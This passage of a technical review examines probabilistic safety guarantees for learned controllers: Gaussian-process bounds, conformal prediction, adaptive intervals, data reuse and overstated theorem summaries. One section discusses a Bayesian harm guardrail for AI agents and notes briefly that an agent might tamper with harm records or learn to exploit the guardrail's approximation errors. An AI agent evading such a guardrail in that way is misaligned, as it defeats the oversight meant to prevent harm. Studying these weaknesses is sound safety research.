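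The 2025 method of Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues changes the assumption and adds a safety theorem. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data, sorts them by norm and discards those with the largest norms. With the settings in the experiments, it can discard nearly 80. The limit is then the higher of the largest remaining norm and the neural network's estimate.

With 99 per cent confidence over the random functions, the theorem gives a probability of at least 90 per cent that this limit is high enough. The Gaussian process bound has a δ of 1 per cent, so the algorithm is safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1 per cent. The overall risk is at most 11.8 per cent once we include the 1 per cent of cases that the confidence level leaves out. Most of that risk comes from estimating the norm. A user who looked only at the δ of 1 per cent would underestimate the permitted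 risk by a factor of almost 12.

The estimated limit was too low for two of 200 random test functions. The method ran no unsafe trials in six simulated control tasks or in 30 trials on a real pendulum. In the simulations, SafeOpt with a low norm limit frequently violated the constraint. These results suggest that the estimates are useful, but they do not show that the theorem's assumption holds.

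This assumption is that the true function's norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that a real system is fixed and that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced it. They say that generating random functions imposes a prior, which essentially puts them in the Bayesian setting. The user must now choose a distribution of functions instead of guessing a number for the norm.

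### Harm bounds that need a prior on the true theory

A proposal for AI systems in general has the same dependence on a prior. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the action might be too likely to cause harm. The guardrail uses many theories about how the world works. Each theory gives a probability of harm for every possible action and has a prior weight, which the guardrail updates as observations arrive.

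Averaging the probability of harm across theories can hide a danger if the true theory has a low weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest probability of harm among all theories that are still plausible. If the true theory is one of them, this maximum cannot be lower than the true probability of harm.

The main difficulty is deciding which theories are plausible. In one result for data that may depend on past events, a theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more probable theories. If the threshold α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays plausible at all times.

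The proof resembles the betting argument for confidence sequences. If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its weight does not increase on average. The probability that this inverse ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior value.

Suppose three theories have weights of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, and assign an action a probability of harm of 0.1, 2 and 30 per cent respectively. The weighted average is about 0.6 per cent. With α = 0.05, only the two most probable theories are plausible, so the guardrail's limit is 2 per cent. With α = 0.005, all three are plausible, and the limit rises to 30 per cent. If δ is 10 per cent, the 2 per cent limit is valid only if the true theory started with a prior weight above 50 per cent, while the 30 per cent limit requires a prior weight above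 5 per cent.

The user therefore has to know a minimum prior weight for the true theory, which nobody can identify. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and a δ of 5 per cent, α must be below about one in 20,500. If the true theory has a prior weight of zero, no α is small enough.

This excludes some simple cases. The factory's normal distribution for braking strength gives zero weight to every exact value, so the bound does not cover a vehicle that uses that distribution as its prior. The engineer could replace it with a list of possible values, such as 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 m/s², but a true value of 6.04 m/s² would still have zero weight.

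Bengio and colleagues also prove a result for independent observations from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, and that theory's probability of harm is at least the true one. The result again requires a countable set of theories and a positive prior weight on the true one. The theorem gives no bound on how much data is enough, so an operator cannot tell when the protection begins.

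If the true theory is missing, the weight can still concentrate on the theories that are closest to it in predicting the observations. But the harm bound doesn't follow, because a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still give a rare kind of harm too low a probability.

In the paper's experiment, an agent chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and an episode ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. The prior gives equal weight to 1,024 possible reward patterns, which always include the true one, so the assumption holds by construction. Each guardrail was tested over 10,000 episodes. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that uses the weighted average.

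In a separate test without a guardrail, when α was larger, the calculated probability of harm was at or above the true probability more often than the theorem required. However, for actions with a 50 per cent true probability of harm, the calculated probability was usually too low when α was large. The good overall result came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less.

Some theories remain indistinguishable however much data the system collects. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, both make the same predictions, so their relative weights do not change. If the recording fails, the data favour the wrong theory. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay plausible until the first failure. The guardrail can then block an action that would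 tamper with the record, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

Bengio and colleagues hope that bounds based on partial theories could remove the need for a single theory that describes everything correctly. Their present bounds also assume exact weights, which are usually impossible to compute for realistic sets of theories. A practical guardrail would probably use a neural network to approximate the weights. Correcting for the network's errors remains an open problem, particularly if the agent that proposes the actions learns to exploit them.

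## Calibration data and their repeated use

Conformal prediction measures a model's errors on calibration data, which were not used in training, and sets the margin from those errors. It needs no prior, norm limit or Lipschitz constant, and the model can be a Gaussian process, a neural network or any other predictor, even an inaccurate one. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration data, but using the margin can change the cases a controller encounters so that they no longer resemble that data.

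### From calibration runs to a margin

Suppose again that the road surface varies from stop to stop. The vehicle's model assumes a braking strength of 6 m/s² and predicts the vehicle's position at every tenth of a second until it stops. For now, the vehicle plans to stop after 45 m, 5 m before the wall. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe how split conformal prediction turns recorded runs into a margin. Applied to the vehicle, the method has four steps:

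1. Engineers record 100 calibration runs that they did not use to build the model.
2. They give each run a score, which is the largest distance by which the vehicle was ahead of its predicted position at any time during the run.
3. They sort the scores and take the one with rank 101 × 0.9, rounded up. This is the 91st smallest. Suppose it is 1.8 m.
4. The vehicle uses 1.8 m as its margin, so it plans to stay at least 1.8 m from the wall.

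As with Calafiore's tube, each run contributes only its largest error, so the margin covers all times in the run together.

The guarantee requires the 100 calibration runs and the next run to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. If the runs are exchangeable, the next run's score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 91/101 (90.1 per cent) probability of being no larger than the 91st smallest calibration score.

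This argument requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model. A poor model only widens the margin. However, strict safety levels require many calibration runs. A 90 per cent guarantee requires at least 9, a 99 per cent guarantee requires 99, and limiting the risk to one in a million requires 999,999. With fewer runs, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the margin is infinite.

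### One calibration set for many runs

The 90.1 per cent is marginal coverage, an average over both the calibration runs and the next run. But engineers calibrate a real vehicle once, and it then uses the same margin many times. Its passengers' risk therefore depends on calibration-conditional coverage, the probability that a new run stays within the margin computed from the one calibration set the engineers recorded.

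If the runs are independent and the scores vary continuously, the coverage that a calibration set gives follows a Beta distribution, whatever the distribution of the errors. For 100 calibration runs and a 90 per cent target, this is Beta(91, 10), which has a mean of 90.1 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 45 per cent of calibration sets give coverage below 90 per cent.

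| Calibration runs | Rank of the score used | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage | Calibration sets with coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19th | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 18% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 90.0% | 0.9 points | Under 0.01% |

An unlucky calibration set affects every later run that uses it. On average, 99 of 1,000 later runs exceed the margin. The standard deviation of this number is 31 if all the runs share one calibration set, compared with 9 if each run has its own new set.

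Engineers can limit the effect by choosing a higher rank. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate the rank from a binomial distribution. With 100 runs, the 96th smallest score gives at least 90 per cent coverage for at least 95 per cent of calibration sets, a two-level statement like those of the scenario approach. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a simpler, more cautious formula for the same purpose, but at these levels it gives no finite margin for fewer than 150 runs.

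### How a new margin changes the errors

The vehicle reduces its margin from the 5 m used in the calibration runs to 1.8 m. It now plans to stop after 48.2 m instead of 45 m, so it enters at about 24 m/s instead of 23.2 m/s. On a given surface, the error is a fixed percentage of the stopping distance. An error of 4 per cent was 1.8 m at 45 m, but it is 1.93 m at 48.2 m, which exceeds the new margin. If the percentage errors are roughly normal with a mean of zero, the coverage falls from 90 to about 88 per cent.

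The calibration runs and the next run are no longer exchangeable, because the margin changed the speed, which changed the errors. New calibration runs at the higher speed would give a different margin, which would change the speed again.

The effect can be much larger when other people react to the controller. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a prediction model that ignored this reaction. In one version of the experiment, the car recorded 1,000 runs in each episode and used the resulting error quantile directly as its next margin. In the early episodes, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within the predicted tube fell to nearly zero, probably because the large initial margin kept the car far away, where the pedestrian hardly reacted. The prediction errors were small, so the next margin was too, and the car then came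 close enough to cause a strong reaction.

Coverage, meaning how often the prediction tube contained the pedestrian, recovered after the margin stopped changing. It stayed close to zero with a margin that was calibrated once and never updated. These figures don't measure how often the car hit anyone.

### Repairs and their extra assumptions

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues correct for the change before it happens. Suppose the engineers know that the error in the vehicle's stopping distance never exceeds 10 per cent. Planning to stop 1 m later can then increase the error of any run by at most 0.1 m. If we treat the calibrated 1.8 m as exact, a new margin r is large enough if

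r ≥ 1.8 + 0.1 × (5 − r).

The smallest such margin is 2.09 m. With this margin, the vehicle plans to stop after 47.9 m, where a 4 per cent error is 1.92 m, so coverage stays above 90 per cent. The vehicle then records new runs with this margin and repeats the calculation. The next margin is 1.93 m, and later ones settle at 1.92 m.

This method uses adversarially robust conformal prediction, treating the change of policy as if an opponent had shifted every trajectory by the largest possible amount. It needs an initial margin already known to be safe and a limit on how strongly the surroundings can react to a change in the controls. The faster formula also needs a limit on how much the plan changes when the margin changes. In the pedestrian simulation, the method kept coverage at the 90 per cent target while the margin shrank.

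The stated confidence applies to each episode separately. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allowed a 5 per cent chance of an unrepresentative calibration set per episode. Over 20 episodes, these chances add up to 100 per cent, so the union bound gives no guarantee that coverage is adequate in all of them. Their proof that the margin converges also requires the product of the two limits, 0.1 in the braking example, to be below one third. In a second experiment with quadcopters (small drones with four rotors), the margin still settled, but the product was 0.6, so the proof does not cover that case.

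The quadcopter experiment was also an easy test. All the methods avoided every collision, even those without the correction, because the five other quadcopters had been trained to keep their distance. The researchers calculated a separate 90 per cent margin for each of the five and used the largest. This guarantees 90 per cent coverage for each quadcopter, but only 50 per cent for all five together. The measured coverage was above 90 per cent.

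Cherenson and Panagou avoid this problem by treating a whole mission as one calibration case. If at least four of five robots must stay within their margins, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five robots' scores. The errors of robots in the same mission can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the missions are independent. However, this makes the sample smaller, since 100 missions with five robots each provide 100 scores instead of 500.

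Their correction for a new margin works like that of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues. It requires a known limit on how much a change in the margins can raise the score of practically any possible mission. If no margin satisfies the resulting condition, the robots return to an initial margin, which must still be safe.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, divide the possible situations, including the planned controls, into regions and calibrate each region separately, without updating the calibration data. They assume that the distribution of prediction errors changes only gradually within a region. They measure this change by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance within a region is at most 0.05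 and the permitted risk is 15 per cent, the controller uses the 90th percentile of the calibration errors instead of the 85th.

In a simulated pedestrian crossing, this correction reduced the collision rate from around 3.5 per cent to 0.3 per cent. However, the 15 per cent risk in these experiments applied to each time step, and each plan had ten steps. The formal guarantee is therefore too weak to limit the risk over a whole plan, and the low collision rate is an experimental result.

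When Wang and colleagues used larger regions, the many small errors at low speeds hid the larger errors at high speeds, and collisions increased. They also concede that the error distribution can change sharply where a pedestrian switches from waiting to crossing.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Main extra assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | A whole run with the next policy | A safe first margin and a limit on how strongly the surroundings react |
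| Cherenson and Panagou | A whole mission for each type of robot | A safe fallback margin and a limit on how much the mission score can change |
| Wang and colleagues | Each time step, within a region | A limit on how fast the error distribution changes within the region |

Each method assumes a limit on change instead of exchangeability. Finite data cannot confirm this limit, just as they cannot confirm a Lipschitz constant. Conformal prediction therefore avoids assumptions about the system only if the system's behaviour does not depend on the margin.

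### When the shift exceeds the limit

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, checked whether such a limit held in practice. They built a monitor that predicts collisions a few steps ahead and tested it on a simulated model car in a hallway and a simulated race car among other vehicles. The methods they compared included robust conformal prediction, which Zhao and colleagues proposed for safety monitoring in 2024. This method remains valid if the distribution of errors in operation stays within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution.

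For a target of 90 per cent coverage, this distance must be below 0.1. With total variation distance, for example, an allowance of 0.05 raises the required quantile from 90 to 95 per cent, and an allowance of 0.1 raises it to 100 per cent, the highest possible. The number of calibration runs limited the allowance further, to 0.08 for the model car and 0.03 for the race car.

The estimated shifts ranged from 0.14 to 0.25 for the model car and from 0.16 to 0.45 for the race car. The lowest value in each range came from runs under the same conditions as the training data. Lin and colleagues conclude that one cannot assume the shift stays within the limit, even under familiar conditions.

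This conclusion is reasonable, but the estimates are uncertain. The researchers took one score from each run they had set aside for calibration, which by their figures gives about 61 scores for the model car and 10 for the race car. Distances estimated from so few scores tend to be too large, so part of the apparent shift under familiar conditions may be sampling error. The much larger values with four or five other vehicles on the track are harder to explain by sampling error.

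Ordinary conformal prediction covered between 64 and 92 per cent of cases, and the robust version only between 36 and 52 per cent. The robust version should cover more cases, because it should use a higher quantile of the same scores. The shift cannot explain this difference, and Lin and colleagues do not discuss it. Their measurements of the shift are therefore better evidence against the assumption than their coverage figures.

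### Long-run error rates

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, requires no limit on the shift. It adjusts the interval after each prediction. If the true value was outside the interval, the next interval is wider, and if it was inside, the next one is slightly narrower. The update rule is

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where α is the target error rate, α_t the error rate used to compute the interval at time t, and λ the learning rate. The error err_t is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise.

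Lin and colleagues used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.005. Each miss then lowers α_t by 0.0045, and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss. Adding up all the updates gives

number of misses = 0.1T + (α_1 − α_{T+1})/λ.

When α_t is negative, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so α_t never falls below −λ. If α_1 = 0.1, there are therefore at most 0.1T + 21 misses in T steps. This bound holds for every sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent, because the proof uses only arithmetic.

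The guarantee limits the average number of misses but not when they happen. Suppose a controller that acts ten times a second has no misses for three minutes, or 1,800 steps. By then α_t has risen to 1 and the interval is as narrow as possible. If conditions suddenly change, the next 223 intervals can all miss before α_t becomes negative. That would be 22 seconds of consecutive misses, although only 11 per cent of the intervals over the whole period would miss.

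A useless method can meet the same standard. A program that reports an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time will contain the true value in exactly 90 per cent of its intervals. Adaptive conformal inference works much better in practice, but its theorem alone does not prove this.

Lin and colleagues' results show the difference between coverage and safety. When the model car lost five of its 21 laser distance readings, the adaptive intervals still contained the true values about as often as the theorem requires. Yet the monitor predicted only 56 per cent of the violations, no more than with ordinary conformal prediction. After the researchers also retrained the prediction model on cases with large errors, the monitor predicted 94 per cent of the violations, but about a quarter of its alarms were false.

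Wang and colleagues criticise adaptive methods for reacting only after errors occur. In their crossing test with a simple vehicle model, a controller with adaptive intervals succeeded in 92.5 to 97 per cent of runs, and their own method succeeded in at least 99.5 per cent. With a more complex vehicle model, both succeeded in every run, so the delay did not always lower the success rate.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the method to decide when a backup policy should take control. A learned function estimates the safety of each proposed action. The filter subtracts a margin based on the function's past overestimates to get a lower limit, and switches to the backup if that limit is too low. In the long run, the next safety value falls below the limit on at most a fraction α of steps.

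Huriot and colleagues describe this as "a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee". The guarantee is even weaker because the safety values are learned. If the learned function consistently gives a dangerous state a high value, the filter records no error. The backup policy is also learned, and nobody has proved that it is safe.

### Permitting a share of unsafe trials

The same idea gives an alternative to SafeOpt, which needs a correct bound on the RKHS norm. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) proposes an algorithm that makes no assumption about the shape of the constraint function, but users have to accept that a certain share of the trials will be unsafe.

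The algorithm still uses a Gaussian process to decide which settings look safe, but changes the scaling factor β as it goes. After an unsafe trial, β rises and the algorithm becomes more cautious. If there have been too many unsafe trials, β becomes infinite, and the algorithm tries only the initial settings, which are known to be safe. Because it can always fall back on these settings, the number of unsafe trials stays within the limit however wrong the Gaussian process is.

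If the permitted share of unsafe trials is 10 per cent, at most 10 of 100 trials are unsafe. This is certain when the algorithm can observe exactly whether each trial was safe. With noisy observations, it holds with a chosen probability, provided the user knows a limit on how likely large measurement errors are.

The permitted violations can again cluster. With an update rate of 1/9, one of the values the theorem allows, the first nine trials could all be unsafe. This may be acceptable when a company tests chemical compounds and discards the bad ones. But a limit of 10 per cent does not protect a robot that breaks at the first unsafe setting, and the algorithm cannot guarantee a limit of zero.

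### Testing policies until one passes

Data also lose their value as evidence when developers reuse them to test one policy after another. Suppose a policy counts as unsafe if it crashes in at least 5 per cent of road situations, and passes a test only if it crashes in none of 59 situations drawn at random. An unsafe policy passes with a probability of at most 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent.

Now a developer tests 20 unsafe policies, each on 59 new situations. If each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is

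1 − 0.95^20 = 64 per cent.

When presenting the policy that passed, the developer may correctly state that a policy this unsafe had only a 5 per cent chance of passing its test. This statement is misleading unless the developer also reports the 19 failed attempts.

If all 20 policies face the same 59 situations, their results are no longer independent, and the probability that at least one passes depends on how similar the policies are. If they all crash in the same situations, they pass or fail together, and the probability stays at 5 per cent. If they crash in very different situations, the only general limit is the union bound, 20 × 5 = 100 per cent. In an intermediate case, where the test results were normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5 between any two policies, the probability would be about 34 per cent.

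Sharing the data can therefore make a false pass less likely, as long as the developer fixed all 20 policies beforehand. The danger arises when the results influence the next policy. Suppose the first policy crashes in three of the 59 situations, and the developer adds a special rule for those three. The new policy is certain to pass the same test, but it crashes almost as often as before in new situations. This could happen on the second attempt, even if the developer has no intention to deceive.

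New test data would prevent this, because the developer could not have adapted the policy to them. But the 64 per cent would still apply, because it comes from the number of attempts.

### Tuning the model on the data that set the bound

The error bounds for Gaussian processes assume a kernel fixed before the data are collected, but engineers often choose the kernel's parameters from the same measurements they use to compute the bound.

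The simplest example of this problem is estimating the noise level. So far, the vehicle has used a known standard deviation of 1 m/s² for its measurements. If it instead estimates this value from the same measurements and still subtracts 1.645 standard errors, the risk of a collision rises from 5 per cent to almost 6 per cent with 25 measurements, and to 8.8 per cent with five. The risk rises because the margin is too small whenever the measurements happen to lie close together. Student's t-distribution corrects this exactly, but no equally simple correction exists for the parameters of a kernel.

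The effect is larger if the engineer prefers favourable results. Suppose each of ten kernels, if chosen in advance, would give a lower limit on braking strength that is too high for 5 per cent of data sets. An engineer who computes all ten limits and uses the highest gets an unsafe speed whenever any of them is too high. This happens in 5 to 50 per cent of data sets, depending on how much the failures overlap.

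Tuning can also produce a kernel that is wrong for the system. Suppose the engineer measures the vehicle's braking strength 25 times at 0 °C and 25 times at 10 °C. The true strength is 5.6 m/s² at 0 °C and 6.0 m/s² at 10 °C. If the two averages differ by less than 0.55 m/s², a standard test at the 5 per cent level finds no significant difference, and the engineer treats braking strength as constant, which is like choosing a very long length scale for the kernel.

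The engineer does this for 71 per cent of data sets. The combined average then has a mean of 5.8 m/s², and with 50 measurements the margin is only 0.23 m/s². In 41 per cent of these cases, the resulting limit is too high for 0 °C. The overall risk of a collision at 0 °C is therefore about 29 per cent, not 5 per cent.

### Splitting, budgets and reusable holdouts

The most direct remedy is to split the data. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas and colleagues, 2019) describes a general design for safe learning algorithms that does this. The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate solution and the other for a single safety test. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no solution. This always satisfies the guarantee, which limits only the probability of returning an unsafe solution.

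Splitting the data leaves fewer measurements for each step. Using 15 of the vehicle's 25 measurements to choose a kernel and 10 to compute the limit raises the margin from 0.33 to 0.52 m/s². The held-out data are also valid for only one test. A developer who looks at the failure, changes the candidate and tests it again on the same data reintroduces the problem of repeated testing.

Splitting also doesn't correct a kernel that is wrong for the system. In the two-temperature example, separate data could have led the engineer to treat braking strength as constant too. The limit from new measurements would still be too high at 0 °C in 41 per cent of cases. Split conformal prediction handles this better because the calibration runs measure the errors of whatever model the tuning produced. If these runs include stops at 0 °C as often as later operation does, a poor model increases the margin but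 doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee still covers both temperatures together, so the risk at 0 °C alone can be higher.

An error budget divides δ among everything engineers might compute, so they can use all the data for several purposes. For ten valid kernels and a total δ of 5 per cent, each limit may fail with a probability of 0.5 per cent. With 25 measurements and a normally distributed estimate, the margin is again 0.52 m/s², but engineers can now choose the most favourable kernel.

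A budget can even cover policies that depend on earlier results, if the developer learns very little from the test. Suppose the developer learns only whether each policy passed and stops at the first pass. The third policy is then always the one that follows two failures, so the list of 20 possible policies is fixed before the test begins. Allowing each a 0.25 per cent chance of a false pass keeps the total at 5 per cent. This requires 117 situations, which all 20 policies can share. If the developer also learns which situations caused the crashes, the number of possible next policies becomes enormous, and this calculation no longer works.

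Dwork and colleagues developed this idea further in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Their method gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-out data. When the analyst requests an average, such as a policy's crash rate, the method computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two values roughly agree, it returns the one from the training data, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out value with random noise added. It can return only a fixed number of these noisy values, after which the analyst can make no more requests about the held-out data.

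In their demonstration, the labels were random, so no method could predict them with more than 50 per cent accuracy. Ordinary repeated use of the held-out data produced a classifier that appeared more than 60 per cent accurate. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent.

The number of questions can be very large compared with the amount of data, because only disagreements use up the budget. But the added noise and the tolerance for small differences make the answers less precise. This matters little when a developer wants to know whether a policy crashes in 5 or 10 per cent of situations. Confirming a crash rate below one in a million, however, would require a tolerance smaller than that rate and far more data than most developers can collect.

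## What published theorems prove and how they are described

A one-sentence summary of a theorem can easily lose the distinctions made so far, such as whether a probability applies to one step or to a whole run. Five papers on learned controllers show how this happens and how to avoid it. Because the sample is small and not random, it does not show how common the problem is.

Five questions help compare a theorem with its description: what the probability is over, which times the theorem covers, which states it covers, what it assumes, and whether the experiments use the constants it requires. A description is an overstatement only if it differs from the paper's own theorem or results.

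### A guarantee for the whole run

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, study a system without random disturbances. Part of its behaviour follows a known physical model, and a Gaussian process learns the rest from noisy measurements. The user also supplies a backup controller and a safe region. Once the system is in this region, the backup controller never violates a constraint. At every step, the main controller works as follows:

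1. It plans a short sequence of inputs that ends in the safe region.
2. It surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that contains the true state if the Gaussian process error bound holds. Every ellipsoid must satisfy the constraints.
3. It applies the first input and plans again.
4. If it finds no new plan, it continues with the old one and then switches to the backup controller.

Koller and colleagues prove in their main theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system satisfies all constraints at all times. As long as the error bound holds, the system can always return to safety. The bound holding throughout the run is a single event, so δ does not grow with the length of the run. They explicitly contrast this guarantee with the usual chance constraint at each step.

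The probability is over the measurement noise, while the unknown part of the system is a fixed function with a bounded RKHS norm. The error bound holds simultaneously at all states and inputs in the operating region. The theorem also requires Lipschitz constants and assumes that the controller has the exact current state when it plans.

In their abstract, Koller and colleagues claim "high-probability safety guarantees throughout the learning process", which matches the theorem. They also briefly mention the main condition, that the method relies on a reliable statistical model.

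### A guarantee for each step

*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) proposes a filter that checks the control inputs proposed by any learning algorithm. The filter plans a path with a simplified, noise-free linear model and surrounds it with a tube that contains the true state at each step with at least a chosen probability. It accepts a proposed input if it can then plan a path to a safe final set while the whole tube satisfies the constraints. Otherwise, it applies the closest input for which this is possible.

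The disturbances may be unbounded, so a strong enough gust can push the real state out of the tube. The filter still has a plan afterwards because it continues the planned path from its own last point instead of restarting it at the measured state.

If the filter has a plan at the start, the theorem guarantees that each constraint holds at every later step with at least the chosen probability. The probability is over the noise and over the unknown model parameters, which follow a Bayesian posterior given the data.

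In the paper's car simulation, the level is 98 per cent and a learning episode lasts 60 steps, or six seconds. The theorem therefore allows an average of up to 1.2 violations of the state constraints per episode (60 × 2 per cent), so by itself it gives no useful limit on the risk over a whole episode. The proof gives slightly more information because it separates a persistent model error from recurring noise. If each accounts for about half of the 2 per cent, the probability of at least one violation in an episode is at most about 1 + 60 × 1 = 61 per cent.

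In the abstract, Wabersich and colleagues describe the result as "provable safety certificates in terms of state and input chance constraints", which states its scope exactly. Elsewhere they write that the approach "keeps the system safe at all times". This fits their definition of safety, a chance constraint at each step, but a reader who saw the phrase alone would probably expect a guarantee over the whole trajectory.

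### One step described as forward invariance

*Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2023) uses a model learned in advance to correct a reinforcement-learning agent's actions. It measures danger with a safety index, which is like a barrier function with the opposite sign, so values of zero or less are safe. For a robot arm near a wall, the index is the required distance minus the actual distance, plus 2.54 times the speed of approach. An arm moving toward the wall at 0.1 m/s must therefore stay about 0.25 m farther away than the required distance.

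The model is built from a grid of states. For each grid state, the data include a control that slows the approach to the wall and the next state it produces. A Gaussian process fitted to these data gives an upper limit on the next value of the index. If the grid is fine enough and the index is suitable, every state has at least one control that keeps this limit low enough.

The final theorem, titled "Forward Invariance", states that if the index is zero or less now, it is also zero or less at the next step with probability 1 − δ. The abstract overstates this result by calling it "probabilistic forward invariance", which would mean never leaving the safe set, while the theorem covers only one step.

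If each step independently had the full 1 per cent chance of failure that δ allows, the probability of staying safe for all 2,000 steps of the arm simulation would be about two in a billion.

However, the stronger claim may well be provable. The model does not change after training, and the system has no random disturbances. If one error bound holds at all states and controls simultaneously, the one-step argument therefore works at every step, and δ applies to the whole run. The paper's general error bound is not enough because, as written, it holds only pointwise. But for the arm experiment, Zhao and colleagues use a uniform bound with a δ of 1 per cent. They could claim a 99 per cent probability of safety for the whole run, as long as the arm stays in the region that the grid covers and the other assumptions hold.

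It is less clear what this probability is over. The theorem assumes exact measurements, so repeating them on the same robot would give the same data. The 1 per cent makes sense if the robot's dynamics are a random draw from the Gaussian process, as in the bound of Lederer and colleagues.

### Results that depend on a calibrated model

A theorem can cover a whole run even if it depends on a condition that the system does not meet for part of that run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) adds a shield to an agent that learns while it operates. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and a backup controller then took over. It allows the action only if the predicted ellipsoids stay within the constraints and the last one lies in a set that the system never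 leaves under the backup controller. Otherwise, the backup controller acts immediately.

The union bound adds up the small risks of the allowed actions. If each step has a risk of one in 10,000, the total risk over 1,000 steps is at most 10 per cent. If the risk per step shrinks quickly enough, the guarantee extends to infinite runs.

This risk, ε, comes from disturbances and observation noise. A separate probability, δ, covers the chance that the Gaussian process is not calibrated, so that its error bound does not hold. The overall risk can therefore be as high as δ + (1 − δ)ε. As written, the calibration condition covers only the steps of one predicted recovery. For a whole run, it must hold for every recovery that the shield checks, including those after the model has been updated with new data.

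Two other conditions are demanding:

- The backup controller must keep the system in its set for every disturbance and every sequence of observation errors. These errors are normally distributed and therefore unbounded. A large enough error could make a linear controller push the system out of the set, unless limits on the inputs prevent this.
- The predicted states must be close to normally distributed. For a risk of one in 100,000, the shield uses a margin of 4.26 standard deviations. If we knew only the mean and variance, the probability of a larger error in one direction could be as high as 5.2 per cent.

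The shield also treats the model error at each predicted step as a new random draw. Hewing and colleagues showed that this can make the predicted spread too small when the same error persists.

In the abstract, Goodall and Belardinelli promise "a provable safety lower bound", which is accurate if the conditions hold. Two other claims go further than the paper's evidence. They report "strict safety-compliance" in the experiments, but the perfect safety scores in their main table are for the end of training, and they openly acknowledge temporary violations earlier, when the model was not yet well calibrated. They also write that the approach "guarantees strict constraint satisfaction at every timestep", but the theoretical bounds in the same table are between 0.90 and 0.99. To their credit, they name calibration as a condition in their list of contributions.

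Tomashevskiy (2026) describes a conditional result more carefully in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. The paper is about driving conditions that change from one episode to the next. A neural network summarises each episode in a list of numbers called a context, intended to reflect features such as traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers. Another network predicts future contexts, and conformal calibration puts a region of uncertainty around each prediction. A safety filter then accepts an action sequence only if the predicted distance to other vehicles is large enough for every context in the region. If no sequence passes, the car takes a cautious fallback action.

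The safety analysis bounds the probability of a violation over the forecast horizon, provided that the context regions are calibrated, the distance predictions are low enough, and the filter enforces them. In the introduction, Tomashevskiy calls the analysis "conditional" and "horizon-level", so it is not a claim about unlimited operation. The abstract reports that the method substantially reduces collisions in simulation and calls the approach promising, but does not claim a guarantee.

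The table compares the five results, except for the constants in the experiments.

| Paper | Source of the probability | Times covered | States covered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koller and colleagues | Measurement noise | All times jointly | All states in the operating region, for runs that start in the safe region | RKHS norm limit, noise scale, Lipschitz constants, safe backup controller |
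| Wabersich and colleagues | Model parameters given the data, and noise | Each step separately, without a time limit | Runs that start where the filter has a plan | Correct prior and noise distribution, limited model error, safe final set |
| Zhao and colleagues | By implication, a draw of the dynamics from the prior | One step | All states with an index of zero or less | Exact measurements, Lipschitz constants, a control that slows the approach at every state |
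| Goodall and Belardinelli | Calibration of the model, then disturbances and observation noise | A whole run of fixed length, or longer with shrinking risks | Runs that start in the backup controller's set | Calibrated model, nearly normal predictions, safe backup controller |
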